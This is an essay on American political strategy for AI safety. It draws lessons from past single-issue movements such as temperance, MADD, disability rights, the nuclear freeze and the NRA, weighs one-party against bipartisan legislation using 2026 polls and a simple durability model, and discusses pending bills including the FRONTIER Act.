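Earlier opponents of alcohol had tried party politics and done badly. The Prohibition Party never won much more than 2% of the vote for president. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union backed that party in the 1880s, and members who objected formed a nonpartisan rival in 1890. The Anti-Saloon League instead worked inside both major parties. Liberal Currents' *What Today's Reformers Can Learn From the Temperance Movement* calls it the first single-issue pressure group in US political history. The League would support any candidate who voted "dry", meaning against alcohol.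 According to The Washington Times' *Anti-Saloon League*, this included candidates who drank.

A small group of voters can have a lot of power this way. Suppose 6% of voters care about alcohol above everything else and normally split evenly between the parties. If they all vote for the drier candidate, that candidate gains 3 points and the opponent loses 3, enough to decide any race normally won by less than 6 points. But the threat works only if these voters are willing to switch parties, so the League would have lost most of its influence by joining either party.

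In 1905 the Anti-Saloon League backed the Democratic opponent of Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, after Herrick weakened a bill to let neighbourhoods vote to close their saloons. Herrick had won by more than 100,000 votes two years earlier. This time he lost by about 43,000, while Republicans won other statewide offices.

In 1914 a prohibition amendment won a majority in the House but not the two-thirds it needed. The House passed one in December 1917, as the country prepared to send troops to Europe, according to Law & Liberty. Democrats voted for it by 141 to 64 and Republicans by 137 to 62, which is 69% of each party. The Senate had approved it that summer with the votes of 36 of 48 Democrats and 29 of 37 Republicans.

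The League managed this without reliable help from presidents. William Howard Taft, a Republican, vetoed a 1913 bill against shipping alcohol into dry states. Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, vetoed the Volstead Act of 1919, which the League had drafted to put the amendment into effect. Congress overrode both vetoes.

The League was controversial even though it had support in both parties. It associated alcohol with immigrants, big cities and crime, according to VICE's *How Prohibition Set the Model for Today's Culture Wars*. The issue divided rural Protestants from Catholics and immigrants in the cities, and each party had many members from both groups.

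The balance ended in 1928, when the Democrats nominated Al Smith, a Catholic who opposed Prohibition, and many League leaders campaigned for the Republican Herbert Hoover. Four years later, Franklin Roosevelt won on a Democratic platform that called for repeal, and the states repealed the Prohibition amendment in December 1933. The League had enough allies in both parties to get the amendment passed, but they could not prevent its repeal when millions of people were breaking the law.

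### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in California in September 1980, after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter, Cari. By 1985 the group had more than 300 chapters and about 600,000 volunteers and donors. It campaigned for harsher penalties and then for a national drinking age of 21. About 30 states had lowered their drinking ages in the 1970s, and teenagers were driving across state lines to buy alcohol.

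The National Minimum Drinking Age Act of 1984 withheld part of a state's federal highway money if the state let people under 21 buy alcohol. (The Senate's version of the 2025 moratorium would have used federal money against state AI laws in a similar way.) Many conservatives saw the 1984 measure as federal interference, and Ronald Reagan at first agreed. He changed his mind in June 1984, when the measure was already close to passing and his transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, supported it.

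Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat, led the effort in the Senate, which passed the measure by 81 to 16. With only 16 votes against, most senators in each party must have voted in favour. Reagan signed the law on 17 July.

MADD had several advantages that AI safety groups lack. Everyone could understand the harm, and its best-known members had suffered it themselves, so nobody could plausibly call them a front for other interests. The restrictions fell mainly on people aged 18 to 20, who vote less than older people do. Alcohol companies stood to lose only part of their market.

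The law has lasted. The Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in 1987, and every state had complied by 1988. In 2014, Gallup found that 74% of Americans opposed lowering the drinking age to 18.

MADD met more resistance when its demands affected ordinary adult drinkers. In 1998 the Senate voted 62 to 32 to make states lower the legal alcohol limit for drivers to 0.08%. Restaurants and alcohol sellers lobbied against the measure, House leaders blocked a vote on it, and a version became law only in 2000. Lightner, who had left MADD by then, thought the group was turning into a campaign against drinking itself.

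### Disability rights

The disability rights movement wanted a law against discrimination in jobs, transport, shops and public services. It had used confrontational tactics against administrations of both parties. In April 1977, under the Democrat Jimmy Carter, disabled protesters occupied federal buildings to make the government issue rules it had delayed for years. The occupation in San Francisco lasted more than three weeks.

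A federal advisory council whose members Reagan had appointed proposed what became the Americans with Disabilities Act. Lowell Weicker, a Republican, and Tony Coelho, a Democrat, introduced the first version in Congress in 1988. Its best-known advocate was Justin Dart Jr., a Republican who used a wheelchair and toured every state to collect accounts of discrimination. George H. W. Bush promised to support such a law when he ran for president that year.

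Disability affects families regardless of party, so the movement had allies it did not have to recruit. Coelho had epilepsy. Tom Harkin, the Democrat who led the bill in the Senate, had a deaf brother, and the Republican leader, Bob Dole, had lost the use of his right arm in the Second World War. In the law, Congress put the number of disabled Americans at 43 million.

Businesses objected to the Americans with Disabilities Act because of the cost of ramps, lifts and lawsuits. The bill's supporters exempted employers with fewer than 15 workers, gave companies time to adapt and did not require changes that would cause "undue hardship". In March 1990, when the bill was moving slowly through House committees, about 60 protesters left their wheelchairs and crutches at the foot of the Capitol steps and crawled up. The final version passed the House by 377 to 28 in July and the Senate by 91 to 6.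 All six senators who voted against it were Republicans, but at least 36 of the other 39 Republicans voted for it.

Few voters seem to have been paying attention. A 1991 Louis Harris survey found that fewer than one in five adults had heard of the new law. The movement had an organised base and powerful allies, but its issue never became prominent enough for either party to campaign against it.

After courts narrowed the law, Congress restored much of it in 2008. The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote, and George W. Bush signed it. Agreement between the parties has weakened since. In 2012 a UN treaty on disability rights, modelled partly on the American law, won 61 votes to 38 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds it needed. All 38 opponents were Republicans, although Bob Dole had come to the chamber in a wheelchair to support the treaty. Dart had already left the Republican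 Party in the mid-1990s.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote the proposal in 1980. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the historian Lawrence Wittner describes the organisers' deliberate efforts to win mainstream support. Some peace groups had wanted the United States to stop on its own, and Forsberg persuaded them to ask both countries to stop. The campaign put its headquarters in St Louis instead of on the East Coast, and planned to win over churches, unions and "Middle America" before entering electoral politics.

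The nuclear freeze movement grew quickly. More than 2.3 million people signed its petitions, and nearly a million joined a rally in New York in June 1982. Ten states voted on the freeze that year, and nine approved it. In New Jersey, it won in every county, according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. California approved it by 52% to 48% while electing a Republican senator who opposed it. Support averaged 72% across five polls in 1983, with 20% opposed.

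The campaign also had Republican allies in Congress. Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced the main freeze resolution in March 1982. Henry Jackson, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, proposed a rival resolution that would freeze arsenals only at equal and much lower levels (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The House Foreign Affairs Committee then approved a freeze by 26 to 9, with seven Republicans in favour (The Christian Science Monitor, *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*).

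Reagan opposed the freeze from the start, because it would have stopped the weapons programme at the centre of his defence policy. Robert McFarlane, who later became his national security adviser, chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies who travelled the country arguing against it. McFarlane told Wittner that they saw the freeze as potentially "a serious partisan political threat" to Reagan's re-election. In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 for a milder resolution that Reagan supported. The House had only about 190 Republicans, so at least a dozen Democrats must have voted with him.

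By then some Democrats were using the issue against Republicans. That April, the Federation of American Scientists had suggested that the freeze could become a "nuclear right to life movement", able to punish legislators at the polls. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November* named a New York contest between two sitting congressmen, Democrat Peter Peyser and Republican Benjamin Gilman, as probably the clearest test. Peyser made the freeze one of his main issues, but Gilman won. Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican whose challenger also attacked him over the freeze, kept his seat as well.

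In November 1982 Reagan also said that "foreign agents" had helped to start the campaign, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it. The accusation still had some effect. In a poll for TIME that December, 39% of 1,019 registered voters thought foreign communists had duped the movement's leaders. Only 32% saw it as a genuine grassroots movement, down from 38% in June, and 54% thought it consisted mostly of people who had often protested before.

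Support for the freeze itself hardly changed between 1982 and 1983, so people evidently could distrust the movement and still want what it asked for. This is reassuring for AI safety groups accused of foreign funding and astroturfing, at least where voters are concerned. The stable support also fits *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), which compared more than 500 opinion surveys with government decisions on arms control. It found that the public formed its views mainly from events in the news, and found no evidence that those views spread down from political elites. Graham's findings seriously conflict with Zaller's view, although Graham was studying a subject that nearly everyone had heard of.

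Politicians split more along party lines than voters did. On 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, with about 60 Republicans in favour and more than 100 against. Illinois Issues (1983) reported that every Republican member from Illinois voted against it and every Democrat but one voted for it. The freeze won 76 more votes than it had the previous August, but Democrats had gained 26 seats since then and the resolution had become much weaker. It was non-binding and, according to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, allowed the United States to keep modernising and deploying weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. Reagan said the next day that he could not "responsibly support" even this version (Reagan Library (1983)).

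Later that month, Congress voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile. In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside a freeze amendment by Kennedy (Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*). The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and their presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 states.

The historian Henry Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, blames the freeze campaign's failure in 1984 partly on its alliance with a Democratic Party that was "only lukewarm" about a freeze. Politicians could endorse a freeze and vote for the MX missile a week later. Maar also thinks Reagan took over the movement's appeal. A White House aide had advised adopting "freeze language" to co-opt the movement's supporters. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, as a way to make nuclear weapons useless. In Meguid's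 terms, Reagan adopted the issue but offered his own remedy, much as Trump did with the voluntary accord on AI.

Wittner nevertheless considers the campaign a success. In April 1982, about a month after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a class of missiles, and the Senate approved it 93 to 5. The change in Reagan's language is fairly good evidence of the movement's influence, because it came quickly and internal memos show how worried his staff were. The treaty is weaker evidence, because the movement had faded by then, Gorbachev had come to power, and several historians think Reagan had long wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. But the vote suggests that Republican senators would accept arms control from a Republican president after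 rejecting it from Kennedy.

### The National Rifle Association

The National Rifle Association (NRA) used the League's methods and had several million members, but it still lost the support of one party. It began in 1871 as a marksmanship club. At its 1977 convention in Cincinnati, members who wanted to fight gun control took over from leaders more interested in hunting and target shooting. The NRA graded politicians on their votes and supported those with good grades in either party. John Dingell, a powerful Michigan Democrat, sat on its board until 1994.

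In 1994, 77 House Democrats, about 30% of those voting, voted against a ban on assault weapons. Only five, about 2%, voted against a similar ban in 2022. More than a third of the NRA's donations to congressional candidates went to Democrats in 1992, compared with almost nothing by 2016.

The NRA was partly responsible, since it endorsed Republican presidential candidates from Reagan onwards and later took up other conservative causes. But the Democratic Party also changed, as most of its rural members of Congress, who had been the NRA's main allies, lost their seats or retired. A group that backs politicians in both parties based on how they vote will drift towards one party if the other stops electing people who agree with it.

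### The cases compared

| | Anti-Saloon League | MADD | Disability rights | Nuclear freeze | NRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to an organised industry | Destroyed it | Small | Moderate, spread over many businesses | Large for weapons makers | None |
| Cost to ordinary people | High for drinkers | High only for those under 21 | Low | None directly, but many feared a Soviet advantage | Disputed |
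| Single-issue discipline | Strict | Strict | Fairly strict | Strict demand, but close ties to wider peace groups | Strict at first, looser later |
| Visible leaders | Protestant ministers and lawyers | Bereaved mothers | Disabled people from both parties | Peace activists, scientists and Kennedy | Gun owners and lobbyists |
| President's side | Taft and Wilson each vetoed a law it wanted | Reagan opposed, then in favour | Bush in favour | Reagan opposed | Reagan in favour, Clinton opposed |
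| Support in both parties | Lasted until the late 1920s | Lasted | Mostly lasted | Lasted among voters but not in Congress | Faded after 1994 |

The two movements that did best, MADD and disability rights, had leaders who had personally suffered the harm they campaigned against. Both movements placed little burden on most voters and eventually had a Republican president's support. Reagan backed MADD only when its bill was about to pass, so a president's support can result from a movement's success as well as cause it.

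Industry opposition matters less than one might expect. The League put brewers, distillers and saloons out of business, even though alcohol taxes had supplied about a third of federal revenue before the income tax began in 1913. A law's survival seems to depend more on how much it burdens ordinary people. Prohibition lasted less than 14 years, whereas the drinking age and the disability law have lasted more than 35.

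All five movements focused on one issue, at least at first, so that focus cannot explain why only some of them kept support in both parties. It may still be necessary, since the League could not have threatened politicians of both parties if it had also taken sides on tariffs.

Wide public support doesn't distinguish the movements that succeeded from those that failed either. Graham concluded from earlier arms-control decisions that support of 70% to 79% practically forces the government to act. The nuclear freeze had 72% support, but Congress never enacted it. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute also found 72% support for mandatory safety tests.

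The freeze differed from the other movements most clearly in opposing a sitting president's main programme. Republicans who voted for it were opposing their own party's leader on a subject he cared about. Taft's and Wilson's vetoes did less harm to the League, partly because one president was a Republican and the other a Democrat, so neither party could treat prohibition as its opponents' cause.

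Five cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. If each of the five features in the table were a yes or no, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the table would cover at most five. A different choice of movements could easily make another feature look decisive.

### How far the precedents apply to AI

People remember movements that changed the law, so a list of famous examples makes bipartisan campaigning look more effective than it is. The Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional ban on sex discrimination, lost its bipartisan support once opponents organised. Both parties had endorsed it for decades, and it passed the House by 354 to 24 and the Senate by 84 to 8. Then Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist who later lobbied the White House against the freeze, led a campaign against it in the states. The Republicans dropped the amendment from their platform in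 1980, and it was still three states short of ratification at its 1982 deadline.

The parties have also changed. In 1917 both included rural Protestants who wanted prohibition and city dwellers who did not. As late as 1990, Congress had many liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats, who gave movements natural allies in both parties. Few such members remain, and the votes on the disability treaty and on assault weapons suggest that older alliances are now less likely to last.

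Congress can still pass bipartisan laws, including on AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required online platforms to remove them. It passed the House by 409 to 2, and Trump signed it. Teenage victims and Melania Trump campaigned for it, and large technology companies supported it. Like the campaign for the 1984 drinking-age law, this one had sympathetic leaders, a narrow demand and the president's support, and the law cost the industry even less. Bipartisan support would be much harder to win for rules that could stop a company from releasing its best model.

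AI companies may also be stronger opponents than the brewers were. By 1917 the income tax had made alcohol revenue less important to the government, and the war with Germany had made brewers with German names unpopular. Rivalry with China, by contrast, helps AI companies, because their supporters can argue that any limit on them would benefit China. But the AI industry is divided, with Anthropic paying for a campaign in favour of safeguards, whereas no large brewer funded the League.

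The freeze is the closest match for a campaign to pause AI development. Both ask two rival powers to stop building something dangerous, and both face the objection that the rival would cheat or already has the advantage. The freeze's history also suggests that local victories may not change votes in Congress, a reason for caution about the 40 data center measures that went against the industry in November. The comparison is looser for a testing rule, which does not depend on an agreement with China. Trump's position on AI has also been less consistent than Reagan's was on the freeze.

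Writers on AI safety have mostly drawn lessons from movements other than the freeze. The freeze is a difficult case for Heninger's view that a cause becomes partisan because of the allies its advocates choose, which AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* restates. The freeze's organisers recruited a Republican sponsor, Hatfield, won over churches and chose a demand that most voters liked, yet the cause became largely Democratic within about two years. Their choices might have mattered more if Hatfield had been as famous as Kennedy. Kennedy was a possible opponent for Reagan in the 1984 election until he decided in December 1982 not to run.

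*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* recommends neutrality between the parties, much like the League's. The League's record supports that advice, but the NRA's suggests that neutrality may stop working if one party's politicians come to oppose the cause. The successful movements also lend some support to Leicht's objection that AI safety lacks a fixed demand, since "vote dry" and "raise the age to 21" did not need revising. The disability movement, however, got a long and technical law by agreeing on a general principle and leaving the details to a few trusted negotiators.

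## One-party ownership compared with agreement among leaders of both parties

Most people who fear a partisan split want the leaders of both parties to agree on AI safety, as they once did on disability rights. Some Democrats would rather own the issue and pass stronger rules when they have the votes. It isn't obvious which outcome would reduce the danger from AI more. A party that owns an issue is more likely to act on it, but its opponents may later undo what it did. A law that both parties accept may last for decades but have little effect.

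### How a party comes to own an issue

The political scientist John Petrocik set out the theory of issue ownership in a 1996 article on presidential elections. In this theory, a party earns a reputation on an issue through years of attention to it, usually on behalf of groups that support the party. Its candidates then try to keep voters thinking about that issue, because someone thinking about health care is more likely to vote for a Democrat than someone thinking about crime. Some issues have no permanent owner. When a president manages the economy or a war badly, the other party gains what Petrocik compared to a lease, an advantage that may last only until the record improves.

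Patrick Egan's *Partisan Priorities* (2013) examined what voters get from a party that owns an issue. It found that the owning party passed more laws and spent more money on the issue when in power, but did not produce better results or more popular policies. Parties also tended to be ideologically rigid on the issues they owned, and often ignored public opinion when they wrote policy.

If Egan is right, Democrats who owned AI as a political issue would spend scarce time in Congress on it, but would not necessarily write the rules that most voters in both parties support. They might also prioritize other parts of the issue, such as data centers or jobs, over catastrophic risk.

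### Who owns AI in late 2026

Polls from September 2026 appear to conflict on which party voters trust on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll released on 15 September put Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll on which they led (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters. In the AP-NORC survey of 24–28 September, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

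The polls' results differ partly because they offered different answer choices. AP-NORC counted people who trusted neither party, while Quinnipiac asked which party would do a better job and recorded "no difference" only when someone volunteered it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gives Democrats a lead of 42% to 29%. Two earlier polls provide a baseline. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports a survey by Navigator, a Democratic-aligned polling project, and The Washington Times (2026) described another poll in March. The last column of the table counts only people who chose a party, which removes most of the effect of offering different answers.

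| Poll | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Did not choose a party | Democrats' share of those who did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator (Russell and colleagues) | December 2025 | 23% | 25% | 52% | 48% |
| The Washington Times | March 2026 | 19% | 20% | 61% | 49% |
| New York Times/Siena (Rothschild) | Released 15 September 2026 | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September 2026 | 23% | 21% | 56% | 52% |
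| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 29 September 2026 | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
| Navigator Research | 1–5 October 2026 | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |

Timing may explain much of the remaining difference between the polls. The New York Times and Siena had finished interviewing by 15 September, so many of their respondents probably answered before Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown and Democratic leaders demanded action. Democrats led in every later poll, though by only 2 points in AP-NORC's. Navigator's two surveys are the best evidence of a real change, because the same organisation ran both. They show an 11-point swing towards Democrats in ten months, more than chance would usually produce in samples of about 1,000.

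But the Democrats' lead may have little to do with AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, they led by 12 points on which party should control the House and by 13 points on AI. Their lead on the six other issues averaged 11 points. Voters who were unhappy with the government seem to have preferred Democrats on nearly everything.

Discontent with Trump has also won Democrats less trust than one might expect. In the AP-NORC survey, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but only 23% trusted Democrats more, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Democrats therefore have at most what Petrocik would call a lease on the issue, and they lack the record that would turn it into ownership. In August, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) criticized the party for giving "almost no directional guidance" on AI, whereas the Republicans' preference for light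 regulation was well known.

Owning the issue would not yet win a party many votes either. In an October New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5% of respondents named AI or data centers as the issue that mattered most to their vote (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). Young voters may be the most likely to make ownership valuable. In the September poll, Democrats led on AI by 32 points among people under 30, while Republicans led by 15 points among those aged 45 to 64.

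### What one party could achieve

Congress can debate only a fraction of the bills its members write, so a bill that both parties favour may never come to a vote if neither owns the issue. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. A party that expected voters to judge it on AI would have more reason to schedule votes on such bills.

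A party that owned the issue could also write stronger bills if it didn't have to satisfy opponents of regulation in the other party. But New York's experience suggests that one-party control is not enough to produce a strong law. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office when the state adopted the RAISE Act, its law on the most advanced models. Alex Bores, who co-wrote it, had the support of a coalition of 55 organisations. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reports that the text was nevertheless "severely weakened". Companies can lobby Democrats too, and a governor may want a milder law than the legislature does.

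The main drawback of one party acting alone is that the other may reverse its policy after taking power, as happened to Biden's executive order on AI. That risk depends partly on whether enough people would fight to keep the policy.

### What agreement between leaders could achieve

A party that controls Congress still usually needs the other party's help. In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee found that majority parties since the 1980s had rarely enacted their main goals without substantial support from the minority party. Votes from both parties also make repeal less likely, because politicians seldom campaign against a law they helped pass.

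When a bill needs support from both parties, the last few supporters set its terms. If a testing requirement needs four more votes in the Senate, those four senators can insist on longer deadlines, smaller fines or an exemption for models that companies use only internally. Each concession may seem minor, but together they could exclude the systems that worry advocates most.

Agreement among leaders is also fragile if few voters care about the issue, because a leader who changes position has little to fear from the party's supporters. A mass movement could defend one party's law against repeal, or punish leaders of either party who abandoned an agreement.

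### How long American laws last

*After Enactment* (Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, 2010) followed every federal domestic programme that began between 1971 and 2003, and found that changes in the parties' strength in Congress strongly influenced whether a programme lasted and how large it was. *Congress in Reverse* (Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, 2020) studied repeals going back to 1877, and found that they were more likely when a united party took control after a long time in the minority. Both results suggest that the danger to a one-party law comes mostly from its opponents' next big victory.

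Such a victory doesn't always lead to repeal. No Republican voted for the final version of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance. Republicans promised for years to repeal it, and by January 2017 they controlled Congress and the presidency. But about 20 million people had gained insurance, and some Republican governors had used the law to expand coverage in their states. That July the Senate rejected a limited repeal by 49 votes to 51, with three Republicans voting against it, and a later attempt never came to a vote. Congress did weaken the law that December by removing the penalty for going without insurance.

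The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 fared worse. In July 2025 Trump signed a law that ended its tax credits for electric cars within three months and sharply shortened those for wind and solar power. Eighteen House Republicans had asked in 2024 to keep at least some of the energy credits because companies were building factories in their districts, but only two House Republicans voted against the 2025 bill. Credits for nuclear power and batteries largely survived, as did Medicare's new power to negotiate some drug prices.

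People who might lose their health insurance knew what was at stake, whereas many of the energy credits would have gone to companies and future buyers. The climate law was also only three years old. AI safety rules would be harder to defend than either law, since nobody can point to a catastrophe that a safety test prevented. Organised supporters would have to defend them, as patients and their families defended the health law in 2017.

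AI rules would be safer than either law in another respect. Republicans could attack both laws through budget bills, but repealing an AI testing requirement would probably take 60 votes in the Senate. The greater danger is that a hostile administration would leave the requirement in place and stop enforcing it.

Broad support at the start does not guarantee that a reform will last. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik studied reforms that benefited the general public but hurt organised interests, as AI safety rules would. Members of both parties voted for the 1986 tax reform, which removed many special tax breaks, but later Congresses added new ones. Airline deregulation, also a bipartisan reform, lasted because the industry reorganised around it. AI rules may similarly last longer if companies build testing into their work and independent auditors come to depend on the business the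 rules create.

Trade with China shows how an agreement between leaders can break down. In 2000 Bill Clinton and Republican leaders in Congress backed a law that permanently gave Chinese goods the same tariff rates as goods from most other countries. It passed the Senate by 83 to 15, but about two-thirds of House Democrats voted against it. Economists later estimated that competition from Chinese imports had eliminated roughly two million American jobs by 2011. Donald Trump campaigned against the policy and imposed large tariffs from 2018, and Joe Biden kept most of them. Neither needed Congress to repeal the 2000 law, because older laws let presidents impose tariffs.

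The agreement on trade still lasted more than 15 years, longer than many one-party policies. It broke down when a candidate appealed to voters who thought both parties' leaders had ignored them. An agreement on weak AI rules could break down in the same way after a serious accident, and advocates might welcome that.

### A simple model of the choice

A rough way to compare the two outcomes is to multiply a law's chance of passing by its strength and by how long it is likely to last:

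value = chance of passage × strength × expected years in force

Strength runs from 0, for a law that does nothing, to 1, for the law that advocates want. Suppose that a later government has the same chance, h, of repealing the law each year, and that only the next T years matter. Adding up the chance that the law is still in force in each of those years gives:

expected years in force = (1 − (1 − h)^T) / h

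Suppose a one-party law has a 50% chance of passing, a strength of 1 and a 25% risk of repeal each year. Suppose also that a law backed by both parties' leaders has a 30% chance of passing, a strength of 0.6 and a 5% risk of repeal each year.

| Years that matter | One-party law: expected years in force | One-party law: value | Two-party law: expected years in force | Two-party law: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
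| 3 | 2.3 | 1.16 | 2.9 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.53 | 4.5 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.89 | 8.0 | 1.44 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 1.99 | 12.8 | 2.31 |

The one-party law is worth more than the two-party law over 10 years, about the same over 15 or 16, and less over 20. Nearly all of the one-party law's value comes early, because it has only a 6% chance of lasting beyond its tenth year. The two-party law gains value slowly but for longer.

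### Why AI timelines matter

A law's second decade matters little to someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within five years. Such expectations became more common in November 2026, when the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that many AI safety researchers reacted with alarm. With these inputs, the one-party law is worth nearly twice as much as the two-party law over a five-year horizon.

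Delay also matters more when timelines are short. Suppose the two-party law could pass now but the one-party law had to wait two years for a new president. If only the next three years mattered, the one-party law would have one year to work, and its value would fall to 0.50, slightly below the two-party law's 0.51. People with short timelines should therefore favor a strong one-party law only if it can pass soon.

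A law's chance of passing matters just as much. Over five years, the one-party law is worth less than the two-party law if the one-party law has less than a 27% chance of passing. Over ten years, the threshold is 38%.

### What the model leaves out

The risk of repeal actually varies from year to year. A Democratic president would veto any repeal of a Democratic law, so a law passed in early 2029 under such a president would be fairly safe until January 2033. Under the model, its expected time in force over those four years is only 2.7 years. The model therefore overstates the risk to one-party laws in their first years and probably understates it once the other party takes over.

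The protection a law provides may not be proportional to its strength either. A law with a strength of 0.6 might provide 60% of the protection, or almost none if it exempts the most dangerous systems. Such a law might also be a first step, since Congress could strengthen an existing system of audits and incident reports more easily than it could create one after an accident.

A weak federal law can add less than its strength suggests if it preempts state laws. California and New York already require some disclosure from AI developers. If the two-party law has a strength of 0.6 but replaces state laws that would have provided 0.3, it adds only 0.3, and its ten-year value falls from 1.44 to 0.72. Its durability is then a disadvantage in any state that would have gone further, because it blocks the stronger state law for longer.

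Either outcome can also turn into the other. One party's law may become acceptable to its opponents once companies have adapted to it, and an agreement between the parties may break down into a partisan fight. In the model, the two are separate choices, but advocates may be choosing which to try first.

### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The best-developed attempt at agreement is the FRONTIER Act, which the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Its five original cosponsors included the Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would require the largest developers of advanced AI to publish information about their models, assess catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Smaller developers would have lighter duties.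 Baeza Garcia (2026) notes in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors took the bill from a broader one, the Great American AI Act.

The FRONTIER Act would also replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, which has become its main weakness among Democrats. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft proposed overriding state laws for three years. A safety group responded that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) reports that in October many Democrats considered the FRONTIER Act unacceptable because of preemption, and that party leaders resented Trahan for proposing it without them.

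Several Democrats have offered alternatives. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs described a planned bill that would create a federal agency to set standards and let the government shut down dangerous models. Maria Cantwell, who will chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for "constant oversight" of advanced models by the government and independent experts, but it does not mention preempting state laws. The policy analyst Adam Thierer replied that no compromise was possible unless Cantwell took preemption seriously. The parties could therefore make a deal in which Republicans accept stronger federal rules and Democrats accept limits on state laws.

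The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. A November article in Reason explained that it would outlaw AI far more capable than humans, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Hashim and Irwin call it a radical position that is gaining support. In the model, it is the strongest bill and by far the least likely to pass before 2029. It could still help a milder bill by making mandatory testing look moderate, or hurt one by persuading Republicans that testing is a step towards a ban.

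### The votes needed in 2027

On the day after the midterms, Hashim argued that Democrats would need fewer compromises. He expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and narrower limits on state laws. He thought Republicans would be more willing to defy Trump after a heavy defeat, members of Congress would fear the industry's super PACs less, and AI companies would soften their opposition as they prepared for a possible Democratic president.

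At the time, it looked as if Democrats might hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, compared with 13 before the election. This is a large change, because the four most sympathetic Republicans would accept a stronger bill than the thirteenth most sympathetic would. This holds only if every Democrat votes for the bill, which is far from certain.

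Trump's signature is the harder condition to meet. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even with the largest majorities that then seemed possible, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Hashim thinks the defeat could lead Trump to replace his advisers and sign a bill that was unthinkable a year earlier. But Trump could also conclude that a law would mainly help Democrats. The strength of any bill in 2027 will probably depend more on what he accepts than on how many seats Democrats won.

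A purely Democratic law on AI safety is therefore almost impossible before 2029. Its chance of passing is well below the thresholds in the model, so even people who expect dangerous AI soon should prefer a 2027 compromise to no federal law, as long as the compromise does not displace stronger state rules.

### Democrats' plans for 2028

Democrats have yet to agree on what they want. "There is no plan," one party insider said. Irwin and colleagues expect them to divide into more than two camps. Progressives favour moratoriums and protection for workers, while Democrats closer to business would slow advanced AI without banning it. Others want to start with measures that most people accept, such as disclosure rules and limits on addictive features for children. Another group has adopted AI safety advocates' demands for independent audits and tighter controls on chip exports.

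Who Decides, a nonprofit that Bores launched in September after losing his congressional primary, has raised $10 million and aims for $30 million before the 2028 election. It will work through existing organisations in 11 battleground states to build what Bores calls "a shared floor of an agenda". *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Bores told Fortune seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since his own election, and that 16 members of Congress had done so in about a week. All were Democrats, though he said he would talk to anyone.

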